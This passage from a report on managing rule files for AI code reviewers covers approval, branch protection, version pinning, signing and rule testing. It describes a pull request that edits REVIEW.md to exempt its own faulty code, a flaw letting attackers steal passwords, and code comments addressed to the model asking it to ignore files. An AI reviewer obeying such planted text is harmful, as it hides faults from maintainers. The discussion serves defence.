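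Review before publication would have stopped many of the crude attacks on ClawHub. It also lets reviewers notice when a new rule duplicates or contradicts an old one. However, a specialist's correction has to wait for a maintainer. UC San Diego's AI team maintains all nine skills in its public catalogue, so it is hard to tell how well the procedure would work with many outside contributions.

For a single team, Anthropic recommends that the technical lead write REVIEW.md and that the repository require approval from a "code owner", a person listed as responsible for the file. Requiring a set number of approvals isn't enough, because GitHub can count a bot's approval, so one agent could propose a rule and another could approve it. Anthropic also advises teams to cancel approvals when someone adds new edits and to keep the owners' passwords away from agents. GitLab's *Customize review instructions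 for the Agent Platform* describes a similar but optional protection for that product's rule file.

Yang, He and Zhou found that most changes to instruction files got no substantive review, which is why owner approval should be required. Their finding doesn't establish that the requirement works, since an owner can approve a change without reading it closely.

The person who accepts a rule should also ask whether it belongs in the library. GitLab warns users not to rely on review instructions for security or legal obligations, because the model may not apply the instructions every time. If a program can check a rule exactly, as with a required issue number in a commit message, the team can add an automatic check and leave the rule out. This takes some programming, but the evidence for it is good. The coding agents that Dang and colleagues tested often broke written rules, whereas an automatic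 check applies the rule every time.

### Why a reviewer should read its rules from the main branch

Suppose a developer opens a pull request that contains two edits:

1. The login code now accepts expired passwords.
2. REVIEW.md now lists the login folder under "Do not report".

If a pull request changes the login code and also edits REVIEW.md to exempt that code from review, an AI reviewer that reads REVIEW.md from the pull request will follow the exemption and skip the code change. A developer tired of false alarms about the login code might add the exemption in good faith and still hide a real mistake.

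REVIEW.md sets severities and exemptions in Anthropic's service, so anyone who can change the copy the reviewer reads can decide what it will overlook. The solution is to read the file from the main branch, the version of the project that everyone shares, and to require approval for any change to that branch.

According to Start Debugging's *Claude Code 2.1.333* (2026), Anthropic's review service reads REVIEW.md from the base branch (the one the pull request would change) or the default branch (usually the main one), and ignores any edits to the file in the pull request. Since 30 November, reviews that developers run on their own computers have also followed the main branch's file.

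Soldani describes two further precautions. If the service can't confirm how the repository protects its branches, it ignores REVIEW.md altogether. Instructions that lower a fault's severity, exclude files or cap minor comments count only if they are in the main REVIEW.md on a protected default branch. Someone trying to hide a fault would use these instructions, so it makes sense to treat them more strictly than a rule that adds a check.

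By contrast, GitHub's reviewer began reading instructions from the pull request itself in July, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review customization and configurability improvements* (2026). This lets a team try a new rule before adopting it, which Anthropic's arrangement prevents, but the team can get the same benefit more safely by testing the draft rule in a separate copy of the project. GitHub's choice seems acceptable for a small team whose members read every change to the rules, but risky for a public project where strangers open pull requests.

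OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* records a similar danger in another Anthropic review tool, though it involved a settings file rather than a review rule. The tool read the file from the pull request, which could let an attacker run programs and steal passwords, until an update made it restore the file from the base branch.

Reading rules from the main branch doesn't help if a bad rule is already there. The reviewer also still reads the proposed code, which might contain a comment addressed to the model, such as a request to ignore the file.

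### Pinned versions and signed releases

A team that uses someone else's rules also needs to know which version it has. OpenWrt's *Claude Code Review*, a configuration file from a project that makes software for home routers, identifies its review program by a 40-character fingerprint of the exact code. The fingerprint fits only one version, whereas a publisher can move a label such as "v1" to different code. A team can pin a skill in the same way by recording the fingerprint of the version it has checked.

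Pinning protects a team from malicious updates and from well-meant changes that don't suit its project. But teams' copies already tend to miss later corrections, and pinning without a regular check would make that problem permanent.

A team often can't pin everything that affects a review. According to Soldani, customers of Anthropic's service can choose how thorough a review should be, but the service chooses the models. The service has also changed how it uses REVIEW.md. In August, Anthropic's documentation described the file as the highest-priority instructions for every reviewing agent. By October, the agents that look for faults received it alongside the default guidance, and the agents that write the review consulted it. The same rule could therefore have different effects in August and October.

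Signing addresses a different question, which is who published a file. It works in three steps:

1. The publisher calculates a fingerprint of the release and signs it with a secret key.
2. The person who installs the release calculates the fingerprint again.
3. A program uses the publisher's public key to check that the signature matches.

A signature check fails if anyone other than the author has altered the files. Signatures would make it harder to pass off a malicious copy as the original author's work, if people know which key to expect. They wouldn't protect against a malicious author, a thief who has the secret key, or an honest author's mistakes. UC San Diego's and Harvard's installation instructions don't include a signature check. The argument for signing review rules is based on how signatures work rather than on any measured benefit.

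### A test set for one rule

GitHub's *Customize code review* advises teams to start with 10 to 20 instructions, see which ones the reviewer follows on real pull requests, and add others a few at a time. Adding rules gradually makes it easier to tell which one caused a change in the reviewer's behavior. But the advice doesn't include testing cases where a rule shouldn't apply, or retesting when the model changes.

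A small test set can cover both. Anthropic's sample REVIEW.md requires that log lines (the messages a program records as it runs) contain no email addresses, user IDs or request bodies. Six invented changes would be a reasonable minimum for this rule:

| Proposed change | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Records a customer's email address | Report |
| Records another system's whole reply, which includes an email address | Report |
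| Records the body of a failed request | Report |
| Records how many emails the program sent | No report |
| Changes how the program sends emails but records nothing | No report |
| Adds a test that deliberately records an invented address | No report |

The second case is harder than the first because the reviewer has to work out what the reply contains. The last case checks an exemption, since the sample file also excludes test code that deliberately breaks a rule.

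The team then follows these steps:

1. Review each change five times with the rule and five times without it, because the model's answers vary.
2. Count the faults caught and the false alarms separately.
3. Adopt the rule if it catches more faults without adding many false alarms.
4. Repeat the test whenever the model, the review program or the rule changes.
5. When the rule fails in real use, add that case to the set.

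The last step is adapted from ripple-down rules, which also kept the case that prompted each correction. The runs without the rule show whether the model still needs it.

Fifteen runs on the negative cases can reveal a bad rule, but passing them all doesn't prove that the rule is good. If a reviewer raises a false alarm 10% of the time, the chance that it raises none in 15 independent runs is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%. Adding more cases would be better than repeating the same ones, because a reviewer following the rule may raise no false alarms on three harmless changes but raise one on a fourth.

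The full test takes 60 reviews per rule, which comes to $900 to $1,500 at Anthropic's average price of $15 to $25 per review, although short test changes should cost less than ordinary pull requests. A team could save money by giving a model only the rule and the proposed change, but this wouldn't show how the complete service behaves. Most teams will probably reserve the full test for rules where a mistake is expensive. If a vendor can change the model without notice, the team should also repeat a few cases on a fixed schedule.

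The older cases support this kind of testing, but only if the test set includes examples of conditions expected in the future. A message dated 2010 would have exposed the flaw in SpamAssassin's date rule. If the team plans to adopt a new logging tool, the test set should include a change that uses it.

### Rules that people disagree about

Tests can show whether a rule catches a fault, but not whether the fault matters. Some project teams want comments on style and others forbid them, so a shared library can keep its style rules in a separate, optional file. This takes little work and avoids many arguments.

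Installing both sets of rules doesn't settle conflicts between them. GitLab combines the instructions from an organisation, a group and a project. In Anthropic's coding tool, personal rules load before project rules, but Soldani notes that the model may follow either if they conflict. A team that wants its own rule to take precedence should say so in writing and remove the other rule if it can.

Someone also has to decide what goes into the shared file. MYCIN had a "czar", and EasyList has four authors. Both arrangements are quick and make one person or a small group responsible, but those people may favour their own preferences. A larger community could use the "bridging" method from Community Notes on the social network X. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate them. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree find it helpful.

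*Community Notes by X* explains that a rating counts as 0 for "not helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 1 for "helpful". The program then looks for numbers that best predict all the ratings, using a formula that *Understanding Birdwatch* gives as:

> predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the general tendency of all users to rate notes as helpful.
- iᵤ is how generous this user is.
- iₙ is how helpful the note is, apart from people's viewpoints.
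- fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the user and the note. Their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash.

The program learns the viewpoints from patterns in the ratings, so nobody has to declare a political side. It bases its decision on iₙ.

Suppose a community applied this to two proposed review rules. Eight people like comments on style (fᵤ = 1), and two dislike them (fᵤ = −1). For simplicity, μ is 0.3, everyone is equally generous (iᵤ = 0), and a rule needs an iₙ of at least 0.4.

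| Proposed rule | Average from the eight | Average from the two | Overall average | fₙ | iₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on unclear variable names | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Report email addresses in logs | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.45 |

For the first rule, the numbers have to satisfy 0.3 + iₙ + fₙ = 1 and 0.3 + iₙ − fₙ = 0, which gives an iₙ of 0.20 and an fₙ of 0.50. The formula attributes most of the rule's popularity to the eight people's shared viewpoint. The second rule has a lower average but appeals equally to both groups, so it passes and the first doesn't. (The real program also penalises large numbers, which would change these results somewhat.)

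Nobody seems to have reported trying this method on review rules. It addresses a real failure, in which the largest faction takes control of a shared file. But it needs many ratings from people who have each rated many items, and most of ClawHub's skills had no feedback. Bridging can also be slow. A public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found that notes on X appeared too slowly and reported that X had begun testing a new way of scoring them. Agreement also doesn't make a rule correct, because two groups may share a mistaken belief about statistics.

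### Letting the public write the rules

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked the public to write principles for a chatbot. They named the trial Collective Constitutional AI because Anthropic trains its models partly on a written list of principles called a constitution.

As with bridging, nobody seems to have reported using this method for review rules. Most of the public couldn't judge a rule on subgroup analyses, but a research community could decide together whether an AI reviewer should comment on missing code or judge a paper's importance. The main drawback would be the work of recruiting a representative group and turning its suggestions into usable rules.

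### Updating rules and their copies

Rules about AI tools can go out of date quickly. Soldani checked the first version of the handbook against Anthropic's documentation in August and a second version in November. In under 12 weeks, Anthropic had added 41 pages and removed 29 of the pages that existed in August, or about 15% of them.

Anyone who changes something should find out which rules depend on it. The hospital staff who changed amiodarone's code had no reliable way to do this. Anthropic's service helps somewhat by pointing out when a pull request makes a statement in CLAUDE.md outdated. Soldani describes a command that looks for outdated instructions, missing files and contradictions, and suggests edits without applying them. These tools suit facts that the model can check in the repository, and are much less likely to detect that a journal has abolished a form. Neither Anthropic nor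 Soldani has published accuracy figures for them.

Users also have to know whose rule to complain about. When a comment from GitLab's reviewer follows a custom instruction, it starts with the name of the instruction group, so a developer who disagrees can go straight to that part of the file.

A correction then has to reach every copy. UC San Diego's catalogue updates automatically, but users who have installed a skill must remove it and add it again to get the new version. They should check for local changes first, because they may lose them. This gives users control over their copies but leaves old versions in use. A library could reduce this problem by notifying the people who installed a skill of each important correction.

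### When to remove a rule

A review date makes someone look at a rule even if nobody has complained. Hospital committees already ask owners to review their rules, and Anthropic recommends that a technical lead tune the reviewer once a month. The date should prompt a decision rather than automatic deletion, because the owner may have left the company while the rule still catches a rare but serious fault.

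The owner can repeat the test with and without the rule, and remove the rule if the model no longer needs it. Metrics such as ByteDance's Outdated Rate can help the owner choose which rules to examine first, but on their own they are a poor reason to delete a rule. A team can also treat a doubtful rule's findings as nits for a month before removing it, and can easily restore it from the repository's history if it turns out to be useful. Removing a rule from a shared library doesn't affect copies that people have already installed, so the library should publish a list of retired rules with the reason for each.

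### The evidence for each practice

| Practice | Failure it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a reason and examples with each proposal | Rules that nobody can interpret or correct | Weak. Explanations improved crowd workers' judgements, but in very small samples. |
| Require a named person to approve each rule | Harmful, duplicate or contradictory rules | Good evidence of the need, but no measurement of the benefit. |
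| Replace exact rules with automatic checks | A model that skips rules | Strong. Agents often break written rules. |
| Read rules from the protected main branch | A change that switches off its own review | Strong reasoning and a related security flaw, but no trial. |
| Pin versions | Malicious or unsuitable updates | Moderate. Real attacks have used updates, but pinning delays corrections. |
| Sign releases | Impostors and altered files | Reasoning only, for review rules. |
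| Test positive and negative cases, and repeat after changes | Brittleness and changes in the model | Good indirect evidence from SpamAssassin and hospital alerts. |
| Use bridging to choose shared rules | Control by the largest faction | In use on X, but apparently untried on review rules. |
| Let the public write principles | Rules that reflect only a company's views | One trial on a chatbot, apparently none on review rules. |
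| Flag rules that a change makes outdated | Stale rules | Weak. The tools exist, but without accuracy figures. |
| Set review dates and test before removal | Rule bases that only grow | Moderate. Hospitals and ByteDance removed weak rules with good results, but made other changes too. |
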